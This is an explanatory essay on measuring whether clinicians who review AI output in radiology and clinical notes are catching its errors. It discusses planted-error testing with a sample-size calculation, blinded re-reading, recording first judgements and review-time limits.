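Doctors who check a reliable AI less closely may be doing the right thing, because confirming correct results takes time away from other patients. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning where their AI often goes wrong. They recheck those findings more carefully and move faster through the rest. In most of the figures that a hospital collects, this calibration of effort to the chance of error looks very similar to neglect.

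Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 70% of them, making 28 corrections. An update then reduces the errors to ten. Reviewers who still catch 70% will make seven corrections, and reviewers who have slipped to 40% will make four. Corrections fall steeply either way, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Agreement with the AI rises in both cases, and reading times may fall in both. The two cases differ in the detection rate, which falls if reviewers have become neglectful but not if they are only trusting the AI more because it has improved.

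Doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which also cites research linking alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure. The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are using good judgement. Overriding 90% of alerts would be excellent judgement if nine in ten were irrelevant, but dangerous if half of them mattered. Similarly, the German radiologists who read mammograms faster when the AI had tagged them normal may have been saving time sensibly or overlooking cancers.

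A hospital might reasonably accept a lower detection rate because the errors are rare and the time spent on review would be more useful elsewhere. But it should know the rate when it decides, and measure it again after each software update.

### How many planted errors it takes

Airports routinely insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screeners afterwards whether they noticed. A hospital could test doctors the same way by planting errors in AI output. An AI scribe's draft is easier to alter than a mammogram, since software could change one dose in a note and restore the right one before the note reached the patient's record. The system would need to reveal each planted error as soon as the doctor approved the draft, so that nobody acted on it.

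The studies with planted mammograms and radiotherapy plans show that planting cases can measure detection in real work, but they did not test whether doing it regularly improves detection. It might, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. But in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the target had to appear in a tenth of the images to cut misses by about half, and few hospitals would make a tenth of their doctors' cases fake. Immediate feedback may be the more realistic benefit.

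Suppose reviewers caught 70% of errors when a rule was new, and the hospital wants to know whether they now catch only 40%. It could test them with planted errors, but two would be too few because a single miss would change the measured rate by 50 percentage points, as Jarmak points out for software. With 20, the hospital could investigate whenever reviewers catch ten or fewer. That would happen by chance about 5% of the time if reviewers still caught 70% of errors, and 87% of the time if they caught 40%.

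This assumes that the hospital knows the original rate was 70%. If it measured that rate with planted errors too, chance affects both figures and it needs more of them. The usual formula for the number in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two detection rates and m is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the same standards Pedersen and colleagues used to plan their trial. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the part in square brackets is 1.379 + 0.565 = 1.944. Its square is 3.78, and dividing that by 0.09 gives 42.

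| Fall in detection rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 70% to 40% | 42 |
| 70% to 50% | 93 |
| 70% to 60% | 356 |

A collapse in readers' performance is therefore fairly easy to detect, but a gradual decline is not. If the hospital plants one error in every 100 cases, it needs 4,200 cases to include 42 planted errors. An English screening reader with the minimum caseload of 5,000 a year would take ten months to read that many. Ten readers together would take one month, but their average could look acceptable even if one of them caught almost nothing. The hospital would also need more than 42 planted errors for the group if the readers' detection rates differ a lot.

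Planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, or the results will be misleading. Reviewers may easily notice a dose ten times too high and still overlook the symptom that the AI scribe leaves out every week. If they can recognise planted errors by their style, they may also start looking for those instead of real mistakes.

### Other remedies

Blinded re-reading of a random sample avoids that problem, because it uses errors the AI actually made. The rarer those errors are, the more cases experts have to re-read. The AI at Northwell made known errors in about 2% of scans, so experts would have to re-read about 2,150 scans to find 42. In breast screening, where a good program may miss two or three cancers in 10,000 women, they would have to re-read around 170,000 mammograms to find as many. Hospitals can use re-reading where errors are frequent, as in visit notes, but will need planted errors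 where they are rare. The re-readers will miss some errors too, so the measured detection rate may be too high.

Many people recommend recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring on somebody else's answer. His own team's experiment with altered grades gave the practice only slight support. People may also try less hard if they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

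The better reason to record first judgements is to track changes over time. A hospital could measure how often each doctor abandons a correct first answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. A rising rate would show that the doctor was losing independence long before interval cancers did. Pesapane also recommends writing one line about every disagreement, so that after a year the department knows where the tool fails on its patients.

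A minimum review time would stop the worst abuses, such as the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in about a second. It would help less with ordinary inattention, since the students who inspected after a robot took their time and still missed defects. A reviewer can open a scan and simply wait for the approval button to become active. Limits on daily workload, like those in American cytology, at least give reviewers a reason to use the time, because they can't finish early by rushing.

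The Polish study gives some reason to doubt the plausible idea that regular practice without AI preserves skill. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without it, and their detection rate fell in those procedures. If the fall reflected a loss of skill, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. If changes in patients or workload caused it, the study provides no evidence either way. Unaided sessions would still be useful as a test, especially if the hospital mixes in cases with known findings. A doctor who does well in them but misses planted errors in daily work needs a different remedy from one who does badly in both.
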